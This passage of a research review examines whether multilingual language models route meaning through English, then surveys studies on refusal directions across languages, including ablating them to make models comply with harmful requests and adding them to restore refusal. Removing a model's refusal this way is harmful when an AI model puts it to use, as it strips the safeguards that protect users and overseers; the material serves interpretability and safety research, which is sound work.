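Bayazit and colleagues avoided the first problem by leaving English out of their translation prompts. Llama-2-7B still gave English words a fairly high probability across layers. Aya-23-8B gave them a lower probability, and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, gave them the lowest. Bayazit and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found little systematic shift towards English, so this second, mostly English stage of training doesn't seem to create the English readings.

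For a model like Llama 2, the "English pivot" is more accurately called a "dominant-language pivot". That term fits less well where no language dominates. LLM-jp-3 was trained on almost as much English as Japanese and used whichever language was closer to the task. Jais, an Arabic model in the same study, was trained on twice as much English as Arabic but relied mainly on Arabic for Arabic sentences.

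Models may develop a shared stage even without a dominant language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mixtures ranging from 90% to 20% English, plus one on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke each model's computation into features and measured how evenly each feature responded to the different languages. In every 12-layer model, including the one without English, the features in the middle layers were the most widely shared. A dominant language may therefore determine which words are closest to the representations in the shared stage, but it may not be why the stage exists.

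### Do models do better when they stay near English?

If English has a privileged role, a model should perform better when its internal processing stays close to English. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested this with multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. At each layer they used the logit lens to compute

*R* = log(probability of the answers in the prompt's language / probability of the same answers in English)

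so a positive *R* means that the layer is closer to the prompt's language than to English. They then compared a model's average *R* in each language with its accuracy and with the consistency of its answers across languages.

The more a model favored the prompt's language, the less accurate and consistent it generally was. On a commonsense test in ten languages, the correlation between *R* and accuracy was about −0.9 in all three sizes of Qwen 2.5. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between *R* and consistency weakened with size, from −0.4 at 3 billion parameters to −0.2 at 7 billion and 0.0 at 32 billion. Larger models also tended to move away from English. In Gemma 2 27B, *R* was positive from layer 22 onwards.

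Schut and colleagues found the most English in this same Gemma model. The two results are compatible, because an English word can appear among the decoded words while the word in the prompt's language has a higher probability. The 70% figure therefore doesn't mean that the English word is the more probable one for 70% of words.

Correlations across languages could also reflect how much training text each language has, so Lim and colleagues changed the models' internal vectors directly. They averaged the difference between the vectors for English questions and for the same questions in another language, then added that average at the last token of new prompts. Gemma 2 2B became more accurate and agreed more often with its own English answers. Subtracting the average made it worse. Low-resource languages written in Latin script gained most on the reading test. Larger models gained much less,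 and Qwen 2.5 32B sometimes became more consistent but less accurate. This is the best evidence that being near English can improve a model's performance rather than just correlate with it, but it applies mainly to small models.

Work from 2026 extends the question to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave three such models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They cut the written reasoning short at various points and made the model answer immediately. If it answered correctly before the answer had appeared in the text, it had presumably worked out the result internally. They summarized this as

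latent reasoning score = ∫ *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*

where *r* is the fraction of the reasoning kept, *a* is the accuracy at that point, and *g* is the share of correct cases in which the answer was already visible. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems the score was close to zero in every language.

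They also used the logit lens to track how highly the correct answer ranked at each layer. The answers were numbers, written the same way in every language, so there was no separate English form that could rank higher. The rankings rose and fell through the layers in much the same way in all 11 languages, which suggests that the model uses a common procedure but doesn't show that the procedure works in English.

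Liu, Zhao and colleagues infer an English-centered pathway from the similarity between internal vectors. On the same problems, vectors for well-resourced languages, including Chinese and Russian, were closer to the English vectors than those for Swahili or Telugu were. In German this held almost as strongly for problems the model got wrong, so the similarity doesn't come only from arriving at the same answer. The researchers also compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages. But that average includes Swahili and Telugu, so German could look closer to English than to the other languages even if the model treated English, Spanish and French as equals.

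### What the view predicts about safety

Schut and colleagues suggest that models may need language-specific safety tuning if their knowledge isn't fully shared across languages. In Llama-3.1-70B, the lens decoded vulgar words 18% of the time for Dutch, often in harmless sentences, compared with 6% for English, 8% for German and 11% for French. Meta had safety-tuned the model in the other three languages but not in Dutch. Mandarin also had no safety tuning, but its rate was only 7%, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

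The view that models make their decisions in English leads to three predictions about refusal that experiments can test. The first is that signals derived from English should work best. For example, a refusal direction computed from English prompts should control refusal in Thai at least as well as one computed from Thai prompts, and usually better. Equal performance would fit a language-neutral space just as well, so only a clear English advantage would favor the English view. Even that advantage could arise because the English direction was measured with less noise.

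On this view, models that rely less on English internally should also transfer less of their safety behavior between languages. If developers gave Gemma and Aya the same English-only safety training, refusal should spread to other languages more fully in Gemma. Refusals learned in English should also transfer to Japanese less well in LLM-jp-3 than in Llama 2, provided both models understand the request. A fair comparison would have to use the same safety data for each model, because developers of multilingual models may also collect refusals in more languages.

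Finally, languages farther from English should inherit less refusal. Distance here means distance inside the model, which may differ from the distance linguists measure. Chinese is unrelated to English, but its internal vectors were among those closer to English in the reasoning study. In Gemma 2 9B, Lim and colleagues found that Yoruba was among the last languages to move towards the others and stayed apart from them through the middle layers. On the English view, Chinese should therefore inherit much more refusal than its grammar and script suggest, and Yoruba should inherit little.

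## The view that the middle layers belong to no single language

Most of the evidence for an English stage can also be explained by a shared space that belongs to no single language and looks English only because English words lie nearest to it. The invented vector that decoded as "flower" while exactly neutral between English and Chinese shows how this could happen. On this view, a model represents a flower, or a dangerous request, in much the same way whatever the input language.

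There is good reason to expect a language-neutral space in the middle layers, because a model has limited capacity and learning one concept of "plural" takes less of it than learning a separate one for every language. A shared concept also lets the model apply what it learned from English text to Estonian. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the concept inside a model while the language of its answer stays the same.

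### Changing the concept but not the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran these experiments on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They used pairs of translation prompts, with five worked examples in each prompt. In one pair, the source prompt is for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt is for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Without intervention, the answers are "libro" and 柠檬.

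In the first experiment, they took the vector at the last token of the source prompt, an opening quotation mark, and copied it into the same position and layer of the target run. The target run then continued as usual. They repeated this for each layer, over 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layer of the copy | Most likely answer | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon | Italian |
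| 17–31 | libro | book | Italian |

Copying the vector at that position before layer 12 doesn't change the answer, so the vector doesn't yet carry the output language. From layer 12 it carries the instruction to answer in Italian, but the later layers still take the concept from the French word earlier in the prompt. From about layer 16 the vector also carries the concept, and the answer becomes "libro". The output language is therefore set a few layers before the concept. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B the two steps overlapped more, and Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall that found the opposite order.

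This order fits two mechanisms. The model might identify a concept of a book that belongs to no language and then express it in Italian. Or it might use a concept of a book specific to German and translate that from German to Italian, in which case concept and language would never be separate.

To separate these, Dumas and colleagues moved the intervention to the last token of the word being translated, and copied the vectors from a chosen layer and all later layers. When the copying started at any of layers 0 to 15, the target run produced 书, the Chinese for "book". This output combines the concept from one prompt with the output language of the other, but an entangled model could also produce it by treating the copied vector as a German word to translate into Chinese.

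The decisive step was to average. If concept and language are independent, the vector for the German word is a sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *g*, and averaging over *k* languages gives

mean vector = *c* + (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₖ) / *k*

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged. If concept and language are entangled, there is no common *c*, and the average is a blend of the German, Dutch and Russian representations of "book". No translation step has learned to handle that blend, so the probability of 书 should fall.

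Translation accuracy rose when Dumas and colleagues averaged the concept's vectors over five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages. Averaging over five sets of examples for a single language pair produced no such gain, so smoothing out the prompts doesn't fully explain the improvement. They suggest that averaging works like a majority vote, in which the other four languages correct the error if the model maps the Dutch word poorly onto the concept. Averaging across languages also helped in every other model they tried, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. Given the averaged vector in a different prompt, the models could define the concept about as well as when asked directly.

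This is strong evidence against entanglement, at least for simple nouns that can be drawn. It is slightly weaker because one of the five source words was already in Chinese, the language of the answer. A larger problem is that an English stage would produce the same result. If Llama 2 converted all five words into one English-like vector for "book", averaging five near-copies of that vector would work just as well. The experiment shows that the languages share a representation, but not whether that representation is neutral or English, so it doesn't rule out the semantic claim.

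### Averages without English

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the copying experiment at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model whose training data was 50% English for the first nine-tenths of training and 32.5% after that. It compared two sets of vectors. One came from a task with English on both sides, in which the model only had to copy an English word. The other was an average over dozens of language pairs, excluding English and both languages of the target prompt.

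For answers in English, the English vectors worked best at first, though the averages were not far behind. For answers in Chinese or Russian, the averages consistently did at least as well as the English vectors. If the shared space were English, the English vectors should have worked best throughout. The averages also worked from early in training, so the model doesn't seem to have built an English space first and generalized it later.

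Schut and colleagues' finding that English vectors steer best doesn't necessarily contradict this view, because they compared English with one other language at a time. If English merely gives the cleanest measurement of a shared concept, its vectors should steer better than those of any other single language but worse than an average across languages. The comparison in EuroLLM isn't quite fair to English, however, because it sets one English task against dozens of language pairs. EuroLLM was also trained on much less English than Llama 2.

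Körner and colleagues had native speakers check the outputs and found that some of the apparent gains from averaging did not reflect better translation. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" on its own and as "attorney", the dataset's expected answer, after patching. Other languages use separate words for the two meanings, so averaging over them removes the ambiguity. Some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may have the same cause. This weakens the idea that averaging cleans up a noisy concept, but not the idea that languages share concepts, since the model still has to express the copied meaning in a language that did not supply it.

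The degree of sharing also varies with the language and the training method. In EuroLLM, patching helped answers in English most, then Chinese, then Russian. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used concept patching to compare English-Japanese models. The model trained with translated summary conditioning output the copied concept in 58.8% of Japanese-to-English cases, compared with 39.8% for the baseline.

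### A shared band without English

If the shared layers depend on English, a model trained without English shouldn't have them. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by training small models on data that ranged from 90% to 20% English, or contained no English. The 12-layer models have about 178 million parameters.

To see inside the models, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce each layer's computation from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature they counted the text sequences in each language that activated it. If *p*ₗ is the share of those sequences that are in language *l*, the feature's multilingual score is

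*H* = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ / log(number of languages)

With five languages, a feature that responds equally to all of them scores 1, and one that responds only to French scores 0. A feature split evenly between French and English scores log 2 / log 5, or 0.43.

The average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the end, regardless of the share of English. The curve had the same shape in the model without English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. Four-layer models didn't show the pattern, so it may require a deeper model. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta.

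So a shared band can form without English, which rules out the strongest causal claim, that languages can share representations only through English. It doesn't show whether a model trained on 90% English uses English in that band, because the score measures how evenly a feature responds to different languages, not which language's words the feature lies closest to.

Harrasse and colleagues do call English a "convergence point". They report that the overlap between other languages' specific features and those of English grew from 77% to 84% as the English share rose from 20% to 90%. These figures are hard to interpret because a feature counts as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can therefore be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences are in each, which can hardly be true of 77% of features.

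The shared band didn't make the languages equal. The model trained on 90% English failed when asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men". It lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most of the other languages, and adding those features restored the correct answer. The tokenizer also broke Arabic words into fragments, and 89% of Arabic tokens were meaningless on their own, compared with 58% of English ones, so the early layers had to reassemble the words. Fine-tuning a model to improve its Arabic, German or Chinese changed the features in the last layers most. A model can therefore process a language in the shared band and still lose information before or after it.

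These models show how a shared band of layers forms. But they are tiny by current standards and none had safety training, so they can't show whether refusal would use that band.

### Meaning and grammar in larger models

In larger models too, whether languages share a space is separate from whether English is nearby. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that models represent different languages, and even code and images, in one space "scaffolded" by the dominant language. They compared the internal vectors of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. In the middle layers of all four models tested, the vectors of translations were much more similar than those of unrelated sentences.

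When Llama 2 and Llama 3 were given Chinese text, the logit lens showed mainly English in their middle layers. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed Chinese when given English text. BLOOM, whose training data is fairly balanced across languages, showed no clear language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM's vectors for translated sentences were still close together, so it seems to have a shared space without a dominant language.

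Similar vectors don't prove that a model uses the similarity. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) went beyond comparing vectors and looked for individual grammatical features shared across languages, using Llama-3-8B, Aya-23-8B and texts in 23 languages. For each language, they trained classifiers to detect properties such as number, tense and gender from the middle layer, then identified the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these features were the same from one language to another. One Llama feature was among the most influential for all 15 languages that mark gender.

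In Llama, removing the features shared by at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. This shows that the classifiers depend on the shared features, but the model itself may not, so Brinkmann and colleagues also used the features to change the number, tense or gender of words in the models' translations.

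Grammar is hard to reconcile with the claim that models translate their input into English words. English marks gender on only a few pronouns, so a model that translated a French or Hebrew sentence this way would lose most of the gender marking it needed later. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the models' common language may consist of concepts rather than English words, although they expect the concepts to lean towards English. The overlap between languages was about the same in Llama as in the more multilingual Aya, so Llama's heavily English training mix evidently didn't prevent it.

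Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports features shared between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. They activated a concept of largeness, which the model then put into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

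The researchers also replaced this circuit's features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each of the three languages. They had to set the new features to six times their usual strength, which suggests that their traced circuit was incomplete. Although the languages shared the concept of largeness, English was still the default for expressing it. The shared features for largeness often acted more directly on the English words "large" and "big", while French and Chinese answers relied more on additional features for producing a word in that language.

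### A shared space with an English bias

The two views are easier to reconcile if content and output language are separate signals in the same vector. The vector could then represent a shared concept and also make English words more likely, without changing the concept. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), a study of base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

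The researchers picked sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last token of the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a successful run on an unrelated sentence. If the unrelated vector improves the translation just as much, the improvement can't come from the content of the sentence.

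In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying a vector from runs that produced English had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English. The score for similarity to the correct English translation rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the matching sentence and from 7.8 to 28.5 with an unrelated one, so up to this point the vector carried the language and nothing specific to the sentence. At layer 17, the matching sentence scored higher than the unrelated one, 36.1 to 31.8. A reading test with four answer options showed this change between layers 16 and 17 more clearly. Copying the vector from a version of the question that the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while unrelated vectors stayed near chance.

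Output languages in other scripts, such as Chinese or Hindi, mostly became established only at layers 22 to 24. Qwen and Llama went through the same sequence at different depths, though the steps were less distinct in Llama. Qian and Scherrer describe the sequence as an English default, then content, then the specific output language.

The word "default" may be too strong. The copied vectors came from runs whose prompts asked for English, so they would be expected to carry an instruction to write English. Other well-resourced languages in Latin script also switched early, at layers 15 to 17, which may be why the output in Llama 2 switched to Italian before the concept changed. The evidence is stronger that a single direction, the same for every sentence, can switch the output to English without carrying any of the content.

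A shared space with an English bias explains most of the findings, including why the logit lens shows English in Llama and Chinese in Baichuan-2, why averages of other languages can match English vectors, and why models given a mixture of two languages tend to answer in English. The semantic claim is then true of English-heavy models in the sense that English words lie nearest to their middle-layer representations, but the lexical claim is false because the shared features carry distinctions that English words would lose.

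Lim and colleagues made a small Gemma model more accurate on multiple-choice questions by moving its vectors towards those of English questions. This result is harder to reconcile with the view, because the change shouldn't have helped if the bias affected only the choice of output words. Perhaps the later layers were trained mostly on vectors in the English part of the space and handle those best. A weak form of the causal claim would then be true, in which the model doesn't need English but works better when its vectors are close to English ones. The gains shrank in larger models, so this dependence may fade as models improve.

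### What the view predicts about safety

Dumas and colleagues note that safety training in English alone often carries over to other languages, and that shared concepts would explain why. This explanation requires models to share harmfulness across languages as they do concepts like "book" or "plural". That is a large assumption, because most of these experiments concern single nouns or grammatical markers, whereas the harmfulness of a request depends on the whole sentence and on what the user wants to do with the answer. A model could represent the word "bomb" identically in every language and still classify the same request containing it as harmful in one language and harmless in another.

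If languages share a representation of harmfulness, it shouldn't matter much which language researchers use to find it. A refusal direction computed from German or Chinese prompts should control refusal in English about as well as an English direction controls refusal in German or Chinese, as long as the model knows the languages equally well. An average of the directions from several languages should match or beat the English direction, as it did for nouns in EuroLLM. If the English direction still worked much better than the average, that would count against the neutral view.

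Training a balanced model to refuse only in Chinese should also make it refuse in English. Llama 2 would be a poor test of this because it was trained on so little Chinese that a failure to refuse in English could reflect its weak Chinese.

If a model is given safety training only in English, little of its refusal behavior should carry over to Yoruba under either view. The English view attributes this to Yoruba being far from English inside the model, and the neutral view to the model having learned Yoruba poorly. Low-resource languages therefore do little to distinguish the two views. Languages that a model has learned well but doesn't process in an English-like way, such as Japanese in LLM-jp-3, are a better test. After the same English-only training, refusal in Japanese should be weak under the English view but carry over almost fully under the neutral view.

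The neutral view also suggests that a model may refuse correctly in the wrong language. If the decision to refuse and the output language are separate signals, a model with a weak signal for Thai output could recognize a harmful Thai request and decline it in English. A test that checks only for Thai refusal phrases would miss this refusal and make the model look less safe in Thai than it is.

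## Whether the refusal signal has to come from English

If a model had a separate refusal signal for each language, its refusals in Thai would not depend on a direction measured in German. Researchers can test this by measuring the refusal direction in one language, ablating it, and counting refusals in another. Under both the English view and the neutral view, the effect should carry over between languages, but under the English view, directions measured in English should work best.

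### Changing the source language

Wang and colleagues ran this test with PolyRefuse, their set of harmful and harmless prompts translated into English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Their English-centric hypothesis is that a direction measured in English also controls refusal in other languages. Their universal hypothesis is that directions measured in any language the model handles well are roughly equivalent. A model that converted every prompt into an English-like form would satisfy both, so the two hypotheses don't correspond to the English view and the neutral view.

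They first ablated the English direction in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every safety-aligned language. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of these requests, and ablation raised the rate to 87%. A control in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that general damage to the model isn't the cause. Ablation cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2% but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 68.5 to 68.0. Ablating either of two other harmful-minus-harmless directions, measured elsewhere in the model, lowered the MMLU score more but left refusal at 100% and 55%.

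Directions measured in German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect in the three models tested. When the researchers ablated any one of them, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also transferred widely. The Yoruba direction mostly did not, though it transferred somewhat better in Gemma, which refused more often in Yoruba than the other two models did.

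Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, lowering Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. German and Thai directions worked about as well. This is a useful check because many kinds of damage could stop a model from refusing, but few would make it refuse more.

These results show no clear advantage for English. For Yoruba prompts in Gemma, the German, Chinese and Thai directions each raised compliance to above 90%, slightly higher than the English direction did. In most other languages, every direction had nearly the largest effect possible, so the test could not have detected a small English advantage.

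### Parallel directions and weaker separation

The directions transfer because they are nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity between languages was consistently high and peaked in the middle of the network, around layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 19 to 23 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. But the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English.

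A small invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the first number in a vector represents harmfulness and the second represents the language:

| | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| German | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) |

The two differences have a cosine similarity of 1, but the German one is half as long. Ablation removes whatever lies along a direction, regardless of the length of the vector used to find it, so the German direction works as well as the English one. But a harmful German prompt is closer to the harmless average, so the model may more easily treat it as harmless.

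In the real models, the vectors of harmful prompts that the model had answered lay between those of refused prompts and those of harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues shifted these vectors towards those of refused prompts, the models refused at least 75% of the prompts in each of six languages. But weak separation may not be the main cause of failed refusals, since *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that harmfulness often remains detectable inside models that fail to refuse.

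The directions look less parallel when measured with classifiers. Ifebi and colleagues trained a classifier to detect harmful prompts in each language, then measured the angles between the classifiers' directions. For languages such as Spanish, German and Chinese, the angle to English was 40 to 65 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.42). For the lowest-resource languages, it approached 90 degrees. Two of their three models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were also in Wang and colleagues' study, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. A classifier can use any feature that separates harmful from harmless prompts, including features peculiar to one language, so two classifiers' directions may differ even when the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is similar in both languages.

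Ifebi and colleagues also looked for up five refusal directions in each model. Only the first separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result. In Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, the first direction's average separation in other languages was 62% of its separation in English, compared with 55% in Qwen and 27% in Llama. The English view predicts less transfer in models that rely less on English, so the high figure for Aya counts against it. But the figure may be high because Aya handles more of the 18 test languages well. The method also favored directions that worked across languages, so it produced part of this transfer.

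### Directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse that the models had clearly failed to align, so its poor transfer as a source could have been specific to Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, adding Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian.

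The model already complied with about 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Ablation could therefore add at most 12 or 8 percentage points, and a high compliance rate afterwards would say little about the direction. Ivanova corrected for this ceiling by dividing the change by the largest increase possible:

corrected effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The result is 1 if the model complies with every request after the ablation, 0 if nothing changes, and negative if compliance falls. When Ivanova ablated the English direction, compliance in Belarusian rose from 0.24 to 0.99:

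(0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76 ≈ 0.99

When she ablated the Bashkir direction, compliance in Bashkir fell from 0.88 to 0.72:

(0.72 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) = −0.16 / 0.12 ≈ −1.3

So 0.72 does not look like a strong effect when compared with the starting rate. The table applies the correction to all 16 pairs, using her more precise figures. Each cell gives compliance after the ablation, with the corrected effect in parentheses.

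| Direction measured in | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| English | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.81) | 0.99 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 0.93 (0.93) | 0.96 (0.94) | 0.90 (0.13) | 0.97 (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 0.06 (0.01) | 0.44 (0.25) | 0.72 (−1.30) | 0.85 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 0.33 (0.30) | 0.72 (0.63) | 0.89 (0.06) | 0.92 (0.00) |

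The English direction transfers to all three languages, and the Belarusian one transfers well except to Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any language. That conclusion is largely right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction has a corrected effect of 0.63 on Belarusian prompts, which is larger than the Belarusian direction's effect of 0.56 on Tajik prompts, which Ivanova counts as successful transfer.

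The correction makes languages comparable but also magnifies noise when there is little room for an increase. Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for the Tajik direction on Tajik prompts runs from 0.90 to 0.94. After correction, that becomes roughly −0.26 to 0.26, even if the starting rate is treated as exact. The scale is also lopsided, since a fall to zero compliance would give −0.05 in English but about −7.3 in Bashkir. The Bashkir score of −1.30 therefore represents a fall of only 16 percentage points. The fall is still real, since the confidence interval excludes the starting rate, but evidence of a refusal signal would be a rise.

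Several things could have weakened the Bashkir and Tajik directions. Wang and colleagues' method, which Ivanova repeated, discards harmful prompts that the model doesn't appear likely to refuse. In Tajik, that would leave few clear refusals to learn from. Ivanova also checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, so some prompts may have lost their harmful meaning without her noticing. She compared the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir one was almost at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir direction lined up better with English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so around layers 20 to 25. These languages may therefore have a related refusal signal that the experiment didn't capture well.

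The model can refuse in Bashkir and Tajik when the refusal signal comes from another language. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction, compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. A refusal direction can therefore change how the model responds in a language even when that language is poorly suited to measuring one.

The best evidence for an English advantage is that the English direction had a much larger effect than the Belarusian one on Bashkir and Tajik prompts. But the model refuses less often in Belarusian than in English, so the Belarusian direction is probably noisier. A fairer test would compare the English direction with a German or Chinese one, or with an average over several languages. Neither study compared English with such an average.

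### Why transfer fits both views

If a model converts German prompts into an English-like form before assessing them, harmful and harmless German prompts will differ in the same way as English ones, and a refusal direction measured in German will be the same as the English direction. Ablating it would stop refusals in Thai, but it would also do so if the middle layers used a representation that wasn't specific to any language.

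The subtraction used to find these directions also removes some of the evidence one would need to tell the two apart. Suppose that the vector for request *x* in language *l* is the sum of a language part and a content part:

*h* = *g*ₗ + *m*(*x*)

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives

*v*ₗ = mean *m*(harmful) − mean *m*(harmless)

The language part, *g*ₗ, has cancelled out, just as the 3s did in the German row of the invented example. The two views differ on whether *m* is English-like, but under both of them *v*ₗ is the same for every language. Near-parallel directions are therefore evidence against a separate refusal signal for each language, but they don't show whether the shared signal is English-like.

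Small differences between the directions give some further evidence. If English is the hub and each language departs from it independently, other languages should resemble English more than they resemble one another. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, measured harmfulness directions in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for Indian languages. In a middle layer, the average cosine similarity between English and an Indian language was 0.90. With English as the hub, two Indian languages should have a similarity of about 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, but the measured figure was 0.95. These figures fit a common center that is closer to the Indian languages (about 0.97) than to English (about 0.92).

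Yet when Kompella and Mahajan applied the logit lens to the same model, English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" appeared by layer 9 of 19. So English words can dominate the readings even when the English harmfulness direction isn't the most central one. The five Indian languages may also resemble one another because, for example, their prompts are all translations and may share quirks that the English originals lack. Kompella and Mahajan don't report how much of the model's training data was English.

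Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found English even more isolated in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that Wang and colleagues had also tested. They broke the models' vectors into features with sparse autoencoders, which are similar to cross-layer transcoders. For each of eight languages and each layer, they selected the five features that best predicted harmful answers. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. One shared feature gives 1/9, or 0.11, and three give 3/7, or 0.43.

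In Qwen's late layers, the overlap between Arabic and Russian averaged 0.515, while English's overlap with any other language was at most 0.125. English also had the lowest overlap in the late layers of the other two models. These results are hard to reconcile with English being the hub in the late layers. But an English stage should be in the middle layers, and the measure is coarse because it uses only five features per language. The results are therefore stronger evidence against English as a universal template for safety features than against an English-like middle stage.

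Low-resource prompts may not reach the English safety representation. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations with prompts adapted to the local culture. Within a language, the two kinds had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the English ones. This evidence is correlational. Either view can explain it, since a prompt the model understands poorly might fail to reach an English stage or a language-neutral one.

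### Safety training without English

A better test would be to take a model trained without a dominant language and give it safety training only in German. If the model then refuses harmful requests in Chinese, and its German refusal direction also controls refusal in Chinese, a shared refusal signal can form without an English stage. If it understands the Chinese requests but still answers them, the transfer seen in Llama and Qwen may depend on English having dominated their training.

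No study appears to have excluded English from both pretraining and safety training, though two have each excluded it from one. Harrasse and colleagues pretrained a small model without any English and found the usual middle layers shared across languages, but gave it no safety training. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did the safety training without English, but on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining was mostly English.

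Researchers took public versions of Llama whose refusals other developers had disabled, and trained them to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Training on 11 European languages, without English, restored refusal in English. The share of harmful English requests that received a harmful answer fell from 74.7% to 2.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 81.1% to 2.4% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Retraining a model to refuse in English therefore doesn't require English examples. But Meta had already given these models safety training, much of it in English, and disabling refusal may not have erased everything they learned. The new training may have reconnected refusal to a representation of harm that English examples had helped to form.

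Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, and English worked best. The average rate of harmful answers in the other 11 languages fell from roughly 60% before training to 2.7% after training in English, 3.7% after French, 6.2% after German and 22.0% after Latvian. The English view predicts that English should come first, but French was a close second, and Latvian may have done badly because the model is weaker in it. Even training in Latvian reduced the rate of harmful answers in English from 75% to 35%.

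Some of the refusals of non-English prompts were probably written in English. After English-only training, the smaller model became much less likely to answer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts in the prompt's language. GPT-OSS-20B, which Krasnodębska and colleagues tested without retraining, almost always declined low-resource requests with the same English sentence. The neutral view predicts such refusals, but a model that decided in English whether to refuse might produce them too.

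Neuwinger and colleagues found that training on many languages also improved safety in languages they had left out, nearly as much as in those they had included. Because they trained on these languages together, the result doesn't show which ones improved safety in the others. Some of their runs started from the base version of the multilingual model Apertus, before its instruction tuning. Training that version on refusals in German alone would come close to testing whether the refusal signal has to come from English.

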